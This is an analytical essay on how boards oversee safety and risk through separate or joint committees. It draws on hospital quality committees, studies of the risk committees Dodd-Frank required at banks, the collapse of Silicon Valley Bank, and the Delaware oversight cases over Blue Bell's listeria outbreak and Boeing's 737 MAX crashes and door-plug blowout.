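A thorough quality committee can still leave a hospital board less informed about problems that only the board can solve, such as a ward that needs more nurses than its budget allows. As an invented example, suppose the committee spots 90 percent of these problems and escalates two-thirds of those, and the board discusses three-quarters of what it receives. The board then discusses 45 percent of the problems (0.9 × 2/3 × 3/4), slightly fewer than if it had no committee and noticed half of them itself.

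The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, warns in *The Burning Platform* that quality committees often send their minutes to the board as part of a consent agenda, a bundle of routine papers that directors approve in a single vote. With little or no discussion, the full board may not know about a critical problem, let alone act on it. The Joint Commission doesn't estimate how often this happens.

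A board that delegates well can still take its quality committee's report as read. The highly rated boards among the 15 English organisations in *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* did this, but they discussed the items the committee had escalated. At a low-rated organisation where the committee had lacked a quorum for three meetings, the nursing director had little to report, and the full board had taken over much of the committee's work.

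Such delegation counted towards a board's score on the researchers' rating scale, but it was only one of five items in the first of eight dimensions, so it couldn't produce a high overall rating alone. The five organisations with a high overall rating all scored high for knowing their current performance and for how directors questioned each other. Only two had a clear high score on the dimension that included delegation. Those two boards had apparently managed to delegate the detail and stay well informed.

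One reason may be that they had other sources of information. At one highly rated organisation, the chair visited wards unannounced and the chief executive read every letter of complaint. The highly rated boards also had at least three clinicians each, more than the other boards. The clinicians explained why figures had changed and linked issues such as staffing levels and patients' experiences. This resembles the Dutch experiment with board members, in which a minority view did better with a second supporter. But the researchers watched only the public part of board meetings and no committee meetings, so they couldn't check whether the committees had escalated the right issues.

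Escalation also requires a board that can respond. In a companion study, *Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention* (2018), Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues looked more closely at six of the organisations. At one, an executive director said the executives made all the decisions and the board merely ratified them. The medical director there called everything at the board "highly rehearsed". A quality committee could escalate a problem to that board without changing what the executives had already decided.

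Another organisation had such high turnover that stand-ins filled executive seats on the board. Earlier cost cutting had also removed all its clinical governance posts, whose holders normally help monitor and improve the quality of care. A quality committee that keeps money off its agenda can still lose the staff it relies on because of a budget decision made elsewhere.

### Putting quality and money in one report

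NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, has published guidance on bringing the subjects back together after the committees have examined them separately. *The insightful provider board* describes an integrated performance report, a single document for the full board that can cover quality, staffing, waiting times and finance. The committees still do the detailed work, but directors can see how a decision in one area affects another. For instance, NHS England suggests comparing spending on agency staff and measures of productivity with warnings about unsafe staffing. Stafford's board could have used such a comparison when it cut jobs, but only if the trust had been monitoring clinical outcomes.

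The guidance also suggests that outside directors sit on more than one committee, such as quality and finance, so at least one person would hear both discussions. Committee reports should summarise the risks members discussed, not just note that a discussion took place. If followed properly, this advice would prevent the silent approval that worries the Joint Commission. But it is voluntary, and NHS England cites no trial showing that hospitals with integrated reports have fewer deaths.

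Combining figures can also hide a problem a director needs to see. If a hospital has 12 wards that each average four falls a month, its average total is 48. If one ward has 12 falls in a month and the others have four each, the total rises to 56. That is an increase of 17 percent, which could easily be chance.

A control chart shows how far a figure can move before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For counts like these, the usual upper limit is the average plus three times its square root, which gives 10 for the ward and about 69 for the hospital. The ward's 12 falls are over its limit, but the hospital's 56 are well below its own, so a board that sees only the hospital total will miss the rise on the ward. NHS England notes that this danger grows with the size and complexity of the organisation.

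Boards can also get too many alarms. Many use a traffic-light system, in which a figure turns red when it misses its target. A quality manager told Brown that random variation alone could turn a figure red and alarm the board. At hospitals that aimed for zero falls, the figure was red so often that directors could get used to it. Control charts reduce these false alarms, but only three of the seven incident reports in Brown's study used control limits on any of their graphs.

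An integrated report also brings back the difficulty of weighing finance against quality. The finance page ends with a surplus or a deficit, but Mort points out that quality has no equivalent single figure. Hospital mortality comes closest but leaves out a great deal. If numbers sway directors as much as they swayed the participants in Chang and colleagues' experiments, a precise deficit could outweigh a written warning about a ward. NHS England recommends adding explanations and patients' stories to the figures, but notes that many integrated reports describe the data without giving causes or saying what managers are doing about them.

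### Deciding in advance what to escalate

Mort advises committees to review their charter every year and to clarify their escalation triggers, the conditions under which a finding must go to the board. A hospital might require its committee to report any avoidable death, or any ward that exceeds its limit for falls two months in a row. Such triggers stop a committee chair from quietly deciding that a bad result can wait until the budget is settled, though the board still decides how to respond.

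Mort also proposes "Transparent Risk Acceptance", a running list of the safety investments the hospital has postponed. Each entry gives the risk the delay creates, the plan for reducing it and the person responsible. The list might include replacing old equipment, hiring pharmacists to check patients' medicines, or filling vacant posts. The hospital can still choose to save the money, but the directors who oversee safety will know what it has put off. Without such a list, a finance committee can delay a purchase and a quality committee can investigate the resulting harm a year later, and neither may realise that the two are connected.

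American hospitals also have a financial reason to keep the full board involved. According to Mort, the federal agency that runs Medicare does not let a board delegate its responsibility for fixing serious failures found in an accreditation survey. If the failures continue, the agency can refuse payment or, rarely, remove the hospital from Medicare. Mort is the chief medical officer of the Joint Commission, which conducts such surveys, and bases the advice on professional experience rather than a study of hospitals that tried it.

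Triggers don't help if the people who prepare the committee's papers leave a concern out. An inquiry into the deaths of several babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England criticised the hospital's chief executive, medical director and nursing director for refusing to take consultant paediatricians' concerns seriously. In *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, Ham (2026) writes that the inquiry found they had acted to protect the hospital's reputation, and argues that its report neglects the board's own part in the failure. NHS England advises boards to give teams outside the committees a clear way to escalate concerns, with defined criteria. That would help doctors in the paediatricians' position only if it bypassed the executives who had already dismissed their concerns.

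## What separate risk committees changed at banks

Hospital boards mostly chose whether to create a quality committee, but after the global financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to have a risk committee. This is a board committee that oversees how the company measures and limits its risks. Many banks already had one, so researchers could follow the banks that the law forced to change and compare them with banks that already had a committee or were too small to need one. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on separated forums, although Congress picked the banks by size rather than at random.

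### The legal requirement

According to Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026), the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008, raised its overall risk limit several times as it approached insolvency, and its directors tolerated increases they knew about. Senators proposed two kinds of risk committee in response. One bill would have required the committees at public companies in every industry, to protect shareholders. The version that became law applied to large financial companies and aimed to keep banks sound and the financial system stable.

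The risk committee requirement originally covered publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve's current rule, in the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)*, is stricter for companies with more than $100 billion than for those with $50 billion to $100 billion. A company that reaches $50 billion has about two years to comply, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023).

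The committee must approve the company's risk policies, review them periodically and keep records of its decisions. It receives reports from the chief risk officer, who runs the risk department, and it reports to the full board. An independent director must chair it, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. At companies with $100 billion or more in assets, the committee must handle only risk, so it can't also serve as a finance committee.

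The rule therefore gives risk its own agenda but mostly lets the bank choose the criterion for decisions. Wishnick found that it mentions the bank's safety only in connection with liquidity risk, the risk that the bank can't pay what it owes on time. Wishnick also read the committee charters of the 16 largest banks under the rule. Five made the committee responsible for the safety and soundness of the company or its banks in at least part of its work. A sixth mentioned only a sound risk culture, and the other ten mentioned neither. All 16 banks paid risk committee members in the same mix of cash and shares as their other directors. Such a committee can spend a whole meeting on risk and still approve whatever earns shareholders the most.

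### Banks that chose a committee and banks that had to

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of which banks adopted these committees and what followed. It covers publicly traded American banks from 2003 to 2018, as the sample shrank from 475 banks to 206. The share with a risk committee rose from 5 percent to 71 percent over that period. Among banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the share was 20 percent in 2003, more than 45 percent from 2007 and more than 90 percent from 2014. Among the smaller banks, 54 percent had one by 2018.

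Before the law, large and complex banks and banks with less capital to absorb losses were the most likely to have a risk committee. Stulz and colleagues think this is because a committee is worth the trouble only when risk is hard to measure. If a bank mostly lends to households and small firms, directors can judge its loans from the accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, also needs forecasts of how much it could lose. Accounting rules don't cover how to produce those forecasts, so checking them takes time and expertise.

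In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks above $10 billion had a risk committee. Stulz and colleagues compared how banks with and without one performed in 2007 and 2008. After adjusting for differences such as size, complexity and capital, they found no significant difference in share price volatility, severe share price falls, bad loans or shareholder returns. Banks with a committee earned a lower return on assets. The comparison used only 77 yearly observations, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The banks with committees may also have been riskier in ways that the adjustments didn't capture.

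The researchers also compared banks before and after they created a committee, using data from the whole period. They treated committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as forced. This division is rough because a bank that created one in 2012 might have done so without the law. Banks in the forced group showed no significant change in risk or performance.

For the voluntary group, the journal's abstract reports "lower risk", but the results depend on what risk means. Tail risk, the average fall in the share price on the worst 5 percent of days in a year, was lower after these banks created a committee. Volatility, which measures how widely the price moves on all days, was higher. Two invented banks show how this can happen:

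| | 95 days in 100 | Other 5 days | Volatility | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | Up or down 1% | Down 8% | 2.0% | 8% |
| Bank B | Up or down 2.5% | Down 5% | 2.7% | 5% |

Bank B's share price is less steady, but its bad days are less severe. A regulator who fears a collapse might prefer Bank B, so the result for voluntary committees is still encouraging. Banks with voluntary committees also had lower returns on equity and lower share returns, which could be what they gave up to avoid severe losses.

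Expertise seemed to matter more consistently. Stulz and colleagues counted a member as an expert if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had an MBA or a master's degree in finance. At banks with voluntary committees, going from no experts to half the members was associated with a fall of 0.25 percentage points in the share of assets in nonperforming loans, where borrowers have stopped paying as agreed. That is a large fall compared with the 2006 average of 0.5 percent for banks with a committee. Banks with more experts also had a higher Sharpe ratio, meaning they earned more above the risk-free return for each unit of volatility.

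Experts on committees that banks were forced to create were not associated with safer lending. Banks with more of these experts had higher loan losses and higher profits, which might mean that they took more risk. A board that creates a committee voluntarily may choose better experts or listen to them more, or it may already have been improving its lending.

### Two tests of the mandate

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues designed their study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), to isolate the effect of the Dodd-Frank Act. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), explains the method in detail. When the law passed, 52 banks in their sample were large enough to need a risk committee and stayed that large. Of these, 38 already had one and 14 did not.

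A difference-in-differences test compares how much risk changed in the two groups. Suppose volatility fell from 3.0 to 2.0 percent at the banks forced to add committees and from 3.2 to 2.0 percent at the banks that changed nothing. Volatility fell by 1.0 point with the new committees and 1.2 points without them, so the cause was probably something that affected both groups, such as the end of the crisis or Dodd-Frank's many other rules. In the real data, risk also fell substantially in both groups, and the small difference between the two declines was not significant.

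The test assumes that risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups without new committees. This is doubtful, because risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had a committee, so it had further to fall afterwards. That could hide a real benefit at the banks that were forced to add a committee. However, the researchers still found no effect on volatility when they left out 2008 and 2009.

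The other test, regression discontinuity, uses the $10 billion limit. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, but only the larger one had to create a committee, so a sudden drop in risk at the limit would suggest that the requirement worked. The researchers found no drop, but to get enough banks they had to include those with $3 billion to $17 billion, which are less alike, and adjust for size.

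The 2024 version extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 variations of these tests, covering risk committees and chief risk officers, with five measures of risk. The team's summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), reports that risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of the tests (about four) and significantly higher in 14 percent (about 17). At the usual 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about three results in each direction, so there is little sign that the mandate made banks safer. There were more higher-risk results than chance would usually produce, but the tests reuse the same banks, so one unusual bank could affect many of them.

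The 2019 version of the study also estimated attention to risk by counting how often banks used the word "risk" in their company filings. The average rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but the increase was no greater at the banks that had to create a committee. Drexel LeBow, the business school where Daniel works, concluded that the mandates did not by themselves increase attention to risk management. This measure is crude, since lawyers may add warnings that no director discusses. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a new committee necessarily increases a company's attention to risk.

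Fourteen banks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. They may also have needed a committee least, because in Stulz and colleagues' theory, a simple bank with a capable board has good reason not to create one. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if JPMorgan Chase abolished its risk committee.

### A strong risk department

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), which scored banks' risk management from 1994 to 2009 rather than measuring whether a committee existed. The study covered 72 banks that held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The score reflected whether one official was responsible for risk across the bank, how important that official was, and the quality of the board's oversight, including how often the responsible committee met and how much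 financial experience its members had.

Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, even when the researchers compared each bank only with itself at other times. They also cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, who measured a risk manager's power by their share of the five best-paid executives' total pay. Fewer borrowers defaulted where that share was larger.

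These results are compatible with those of Balasubramanyan and colleagues. Ellul and Yerramilli defined the responsible committee so broadly that every bank in their study had one every year, including banks that combined audit and risk. They could therefore compare strong and weak oversight, but couldn't test the effect of having a separate risk committee. A bank can create a committee to comply with Dodd-Frank and still leave its risk officer too junior to stop a trader.

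A bank with a cautious culture may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer gets credit for the effects of the culture. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, which suggests that their habits persisted after the crisis. Further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole link between risk management and risk-taking, but the researchers acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

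Appointing a senior risk officer can also increase risk. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, according to the 2019 paper by Balasubramanyan and colleagues. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which people who have acted responsibly feel freer to take liberties elsewhere. The 2019 paper itself found that volatility rose by about 23 percent of its usual level at banks that the law forced to appoint a risk officer, though there were only four such banks.

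### What a risk committee does with its time

In 2017, one of Stulz's colleagues interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees at financial companies, 14 of them banks, for an average of more than two hours each. The chairs described committees that went looking for information. They all dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, and many spoke to that officer without the chief executive present. Some boards had created their risk committee because of the law, but none of those committees' chairs wanted to give the work back to the audit committee. One chair said the audit committee is like a driver looking back through the rearview mirror, while the risk committee looks ahead through the windshield.

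A separate committee was supposed to give risk its own time, but the chairs estimated that regulatory matters filled an average of 54 percent of their meetings. They had to respond to the latest inspection, prepare for the next one and oversee stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Some of this is useful work on risk. But as English hospital boards found with waiting times, boards working through an outside body's list can neglect problems that aren't on it yet.

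It is unclear how much this displacement matters. Stulz and colleagues used two language models to assess from the bank transcripts whether each committee had enough time for new or developing issues. Among the transcripts with a clear answer, the answer was yes for 38 percent with one model and 75 percent with the other. The researchers also read the transcripts and concluded that the burden varied widely and was heaviest at banks subject to stress tests.

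The chairs reported little disagreement with management about risk policy, rating its frequency at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). Good managers may bring policies that the committee can accept, or the committee may be too easily satisfied. Interviews with the chairs can't show which explanation is right, because few people would say that their own committee approves whatever management proposes.

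Separation also has drawbacks for the rest of the board. Directors who aren't on the risk committee may stop following the subject, assuming the committee is handling it. Committee members can also become a clique that votes together and keeps information from other directors. Stulz and colleagues draw this second danger from work by Adams and colleagues on outsider-only committees, which covered companies in general rather than banks.

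Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) found a similar trade-off in *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring*. When most of a company's independent directors sat on at least two of its main monitoring committees, the board supervised executives more closely and was, for example, more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. But these companies also made worse acquisitions and innovated less, perhaps because executives confided less in directors who spent so much time checking on them. A risk committee also needs executives to confide in it. One chair told Stulz's team that surprises reach the committee early when the relationship with the chief risk officer is good.

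### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, had a risk committee that met often but failed to prevent the bank's collapse. The bank took deposits that paid little or no interest and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. The bonds were very unlikely to default, but they lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, and depositors wanted better returns elsewhere. In March 2023, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank.

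SVB's chief risk officer stepped down on April 29, 2022, and the bank seems to have had no full-time replacement for most of the rest of the year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Keith Meyer noted in an article on the lessons for boards that the risk committee's meetings more than doubled to 18 in a year while the post was empty. He concluded that directors can't substitute for a key executive, in this case the one whose job was to tell the committee what the risks were.

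The risk department had been weak for years. In April 2020, supervisors told SVB that the department lacked the authority, tools and resources to monitor and test the bank's controls, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. They still rated SVB's management satisfactory, and in May 2021 they gave the same rating to management and the board's oversight. Ellul and Yerramilli's score would pick up this kind of weakness in a risk department, but checking only whether a committee exists would miss it.

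SVB also had risk limits, and in April 2022 it breached the one on its exposure to a sharp rise in interest rates. Wishnick writes that the committee let staff change the specifications behind the limit instead of ordering managers to reduce the risk. The change removed the breach but left the bank just as exposed. Lehman, too, had raised its limit instead of keeping to it.

Over the same year, the committee approved ending SVB's interest-rate hedges, contracts that would have gained value as rates rose and offset some of its losses. Closing them raised money that helped SVB meet Wall Street's earnings forecasts. In late 2022 the committee also let the bank pay $294 million to its parent company, partly to allow payments to shareholders. Some of these details are allegations that Wishnick takes from a lawsuit by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.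 The pattern resembles Madsen's finding that airline accidents were most common when profits were close to target.

Wishnick argues that the committee's members knew SVB was in trouble and accepted a gamble that suited shareholders. The Federal Reserve review found instead that directors and senior managers did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks. If Wishnick is right, better reports would have changed little because the committee was using the wrong criterion, whereas the review's findings imply that it needed a stronger risk department. Each explanation could be true of different directors.

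The sources also disagree about the members' expertise. Wishnick says the committee had plenty of experts, including a former technology leader at JPMorgan, a former partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young and a former Treasury official. But GARP (2023), an association of risk professionals, quotes a finding that SVB's board "lacked large bank experience". All three members could have had distinguished careers without being responsible for a large bank's exposure to interest rates.

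Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the review in less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer investigation might reach different conclusions. Like Stafford, SVB is a single failure and can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show how little the legal requirement guarantees. Wishnick thinks SVB's risk committee may have complied with the rule on its functions, because it reviewed policies, maintained limits and met often.

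### Losses to the bank and losses to everyone else

Banks earn money by making loans that some borrowers won't repay, so a good risk committee might tell managers that they are being too cautious. The lack of any fall in risk at the forced banks is therefore hard to interpret, because some committees may have reduced risk while others approved more. A hospital's quality committee has no such reason to want more infections, although it might accept some extra risk to treat more patients. The bank studies are therefore weak evidence that a separate safety committee would fail to reduce injuries.

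Banks are more like other risky organisations when their losses fall on outsiders. When one bank fails, frightened depositors may withdraw money from others. Insurance covers many deposits, and banks that had no part in the failure can end up paying for it. The Federal Reserve may also lend to banks in trouble. Shareholders receive the profits when a gamble succeeds but bear only part of the loss when it fails, so they have reason to want more risk than is good for the public.

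This conflict is worst when a bank is close to failure. Suppose a bank has $101 billion in assets and owes its depositors $100 billion, which leaves $1 billion for shareholders. Its managers can make a bet with equal chances of gaining $5 billion and losing $7 billion, for an average loss of $1 billion. Shareholders end up with $6 billion if the bet succeeds and nothing if it fails, in which case depositors or their insurer lose $6 billion. On average, the bet raises the shareholders' stake from $1 billion to $3 billion and costs depositors or their insurer $3 billion. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and a risk committee that works for shareholders could approve it after a careful, well-informed discussion.

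Most of the studies' risk measures come from share prices, so they mainly reflect what investors stand to lose. A share price can't fall below zero, however much a bank's failure costs other people. SVB's failure, for example, cost the FDIC's insurance fund about $16 billion.

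## What happened at companies whose boards had no regular place for safety

Silicon Valley Bank's board had a committee for the kind of risk that ruined the bank, but stockholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries and the aircraft maker Boeing alleged that their boards had no safety committee and no regular time for safety at board meetings. Most of what outsiders know about these two boards comes from lawsuits in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated. Stockholders of Delaware companies can ask for books and records before they sue, and judges then quote the board minutes in their opinions.

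### The duty to set up a reporting system

In 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery described directors' duty of oversight in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company in trouble over payments to doctors. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. They breach the duty if they make no such effort or consciously ignore the system once it exists.

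The duty requires directors to make an effort, so those who try and fail are usually not liable. The Caremark court called a claim for breaching it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Boards also have wide discretion over how they design the system, and the duty does not require a separate forum for safety.

### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell's managers had years of warnings about hygiene. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, sets out the stockholder's account of them. In July 2009, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant and told Paul Kruse, the chief executive. They returned ten months later and cited ten violations, including another drip and a spider near the ingredients. In 2013, the company had five positive tests for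 listeria, a bacterium that can kill people who eat contaminated food.

The stockholder compared what managers knew with the minutes of board meetings:

| Board meeting | What managers already knew | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2014 | An outside laboratory had reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant twice in the past ten days | Nothing about the tests |
| April 29, 2014 | More positive listeria tests that month, and three counts of coliform bacteria far above the legal limit | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from the Texas environmental regulator |
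| September 30, 2014 | Repeated positive tests, part of a total of ten that year | A sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples six days earlier | Nothing about listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | Blue Bell had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The FDA was working with Texas inspectors on the recall, and more information would follow |
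| March 25, 2015 | Officials suspected a link to infections in Kansas, and Blue Bell had recalled more products | A resolution supporting the chief executive, managers and employees |

On April 20, Blue Bell recalled all its products. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died. The company shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted the existing stockholders.

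The directors did hear good news about hygiene when Greg Bridges, who ran the plants, told them about the successful audit. Because no report was required, he and Kruse could choose what else to tell the board, which Kruse also chaired from 2014. Adams and colleagues warned of such selective disclosure in committees made up only of outside directors, but it could also happen on Blue Bell's full board.

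A food safety committee might not have fixed this by itself. In February 2016, after the outbreak, the board voted to split the jobs of chairman and chief executive between two people. Kruse threatened to resign, and all but two directors then voted to give him back both jobs. Directors who were this reluctant to oppose Kruse after three people had died might not have pressed him hard about a laboratory report in 2014.

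### Why the stockholder could proceed

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and frequent government inspections, and its managers regularly told the board about operations. The court thought the stockholder was complaining that the monitoring had worked badly, which isn't enough under Caremark.

The Supreme Court disagreed. The manual and the inspections showed that managers had ways to learn about contamination, but the duty concerns what information reaches the directors. Strine wrote that managers probably discuss some operational issue at every board meeting of every company, so the duty would mean nothing if such discussion were enough to satisfy it. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little besides ice cream, and the stockholder had alleged facts suggesting that the board had no system for monitoring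 it.

Strine listed three things missing at Blue Bell: a committee responsible for food safety, a regular discussion of the subject by the full board (quarterly or twice a year, for example), and a rule requiring managers to send the board key safety reports. A joint forum with a fixed safety item could therefore meet the board's oversight duty just as well as a separate one.

The court was deciding only whether the case could continue. At that stage, judges accept a plaintiff's specific factual allegations and draw every fair inference in the plaintiff's favour. The minutes are real documents, but they may be incomplete, and a manager can warn a director by telephone. The parties later settled, so no trial tested whether the board had heard nothing.

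### Boeing's board after two crashes

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. In March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

Boeing's stockholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery ruled on the directors' motion to dismiss (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). According to the allegations the court accepted, the audit committee was responsible for overseeing risk but concentrated on financial and compliance risks and did not regularly discuss airplane safety. No committee's charter mentioned safety, and the full board had no set time to discuss it. Managers' reports about the MAX were mostly about production and revenue.

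The stockholders alleged that the Lion Air crash did little to change this. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the directors about the crash a week later, and their first call about it, in late November, was optional. Managers treated the crash largely as a publicity problem and assured the board that the plane was safe. In February 2019 the directors postponed an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs. The second plane crashed the next month. The board did not form a temporary committee to review how Boeing designed and developed its planes until April.

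JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported that the court cited allegations of a misplaced focus on rapid production. Unlike Blue Bell's directors, who seem from the minutes never to have received the bad news, Boeing's directors knew that a plane had crashed. They discussed it in the same period as deliveries and costs, so Boeing more closely resembles a joint forum in which production outweighed a safety finding. However, they also relied on managers who told them the plane was safe, so they might have reached the same decision in a meeting without production figures.

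Zurn let the main claims continue, which were that the directors had failed to set up a reporting system and had failed to treat the first crash as a warning. The board then agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

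### The cases that judges dismissed

The Blue Bell and Boeing cases exaggerate the danger of a board having no regular place for safety, because court cases leave out many companies that don't fit the pattern. If a company never discusses safety but never has an accident, nobody has a reason to sue. If a company regularly reports on safety to its board and people die anyway, judges will probably dismiss the case.

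Strine cited several dismissed cases. Faults in General Motors' cars had injured and killed customers, but the company had a system for reporting risk to its board, and the plaintiffs could argue only that the system should have been better. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages despite having procedures for monitoring risk. In another case, a bank paid $50 million because its employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering, although its board had devoted considerable resources to compliance.

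The surviving cases could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 companies discuss safety at every board meeting and 500 never do, but discussing it makes no difference, so 2 percent of each group have a fatal accident. Stockholders sue all 20 companies that had one. Judges dismiss the ten cases against boards that discussed safety and allow the other ten. Anyone who reads only the surviving cases will find that every board in them never discussed safety. Those cases would be the same if discussing safety halved fatal accidents, because the five accidents it prevented would have led to cases that judges dismissed.

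The rulings also give boards a legal reason to put safety in their minutes. A board that records a brief safety item every quarter is much harder to sue, even if its directors ask no questions. Minutes written after the rulings may therefore show more attention to safety than directors give it.

Even if the stockholders' allegations are true, the two cases are weak evidence on whether safety and revenue should share a forum. The stockholders alleged that safety had no regular forum at all. Blue Bell could have corrected that by adding a safety item to the full board's agenda, next to the sales figures. Boeing's later history offers some evidence about whether a separate committee would have done better.

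### What Boeing separated in 2019

Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019. That September, after a five-month review, the board also recommended a new safety organisation within the company that would report both to senior leaders and to the committee (Boeing, 2019). The second reporting line gives safety staff a way to reach directors without going through the chief executive. Boeing's *Corporate Governance* page now lists separate board committees for safety, audit and finance.

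Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) required the committee to have at least three members, all independent directors and, as far as possible, experienced in fields such as aviation, engineering or production. Its remit included design, manufacturing, maintenance and pilot training. At every meeting, the chief engineer and the chief aerospace safety officer had to report significant safety events since the last one. Kruse and Bridges had no such obligation at Blue Bell. The committee could hire outside experts at the company's expense and reported the results of its meetings to the full board. The charter did not expressly give it the power to stop a production line or a delivery.

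### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some versions of the plane have an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

Boeing delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held its door plug in place, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's instructions required a record whenever someone removed an approved part, and that record would have triggered an inspection once the part was back, but nobody created one. Nobody with experience of opening or closing such a plug was on duty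 when workers opened it or when someone closed it without the bolts.

A board committee could not have foreseen part of this failure from its papers, because the missing record meant that no inspection took place and no defect was reported. But the instructions had a documented history of compliance problems going back at least ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, had accepted the company's attempts to fix them, but those attempts failed. The Aerospace Safety Committee existed for more than four of those years, and its remit included manufacturing.

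The committee was also supposed to oversee Boeing's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. This system did not identify the risk in advance. A 2015 settlement had required Boeing to adopt stricter safety standards. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the resulting plan had been in place for only two years when the company built the plane and was still under development.

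Investigators looked mainly at the factory and the regulator. The NTSB's case summary, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for its manufacturing workers. The agency also blamed the FAA for failing to make sure that Boeing dealt with the repeated problems. None of the agency's 19 new recommendations concerned the board's committee, so it is unclear whether the committee never heard about the faulty instructions, or heard and accepted that a remedy was under way. A stronger reporting rule might prevent the first failure, while the second would call for directors who check whether a remedy has worked.

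The accident shows that Boeing could give safety its own board committee and still leave a known weakness in the factory uncorrected for years. One accident is not enough to conclude that the committee was useless, because a director's question may have prevented others, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the committee.

### Between the boardroom and the factory

Ten months before the accident, a panel of experts had begun examining Boeing's safety culture on the orders of Congress. The panel drew on more than 4,000 pages of documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. People at every level knew little about the company's safety metrics, and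 procedures changed so often that employees were confused.

The panel also looked at Boeing employees who check the company's planes on the FAA's behalf. A reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with these employees, but managers could still retaliate through salary decisions or furlough rankings. If an employee expects to lose pay for reporting a problem, the finding may never reach the safety officer who briefs the directors, even if the directors have set aside plenty of time for safety.

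The panel's report quotes the FAA's view that a safety management system should be a tool for decision-makers, not a programme "separate and distinct from business and operational decision making". The FAA was writing about whole companies rather than board committees, so this isn't an argument for abolishing Boeing's safety committee. It does suggest that a separate committee can't replace attention to safety in ordinary business decisions. Managers who plan a factory's shifts and set its pace affect safety every day while looking at production targets.

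### Changes in 2024 and 2025

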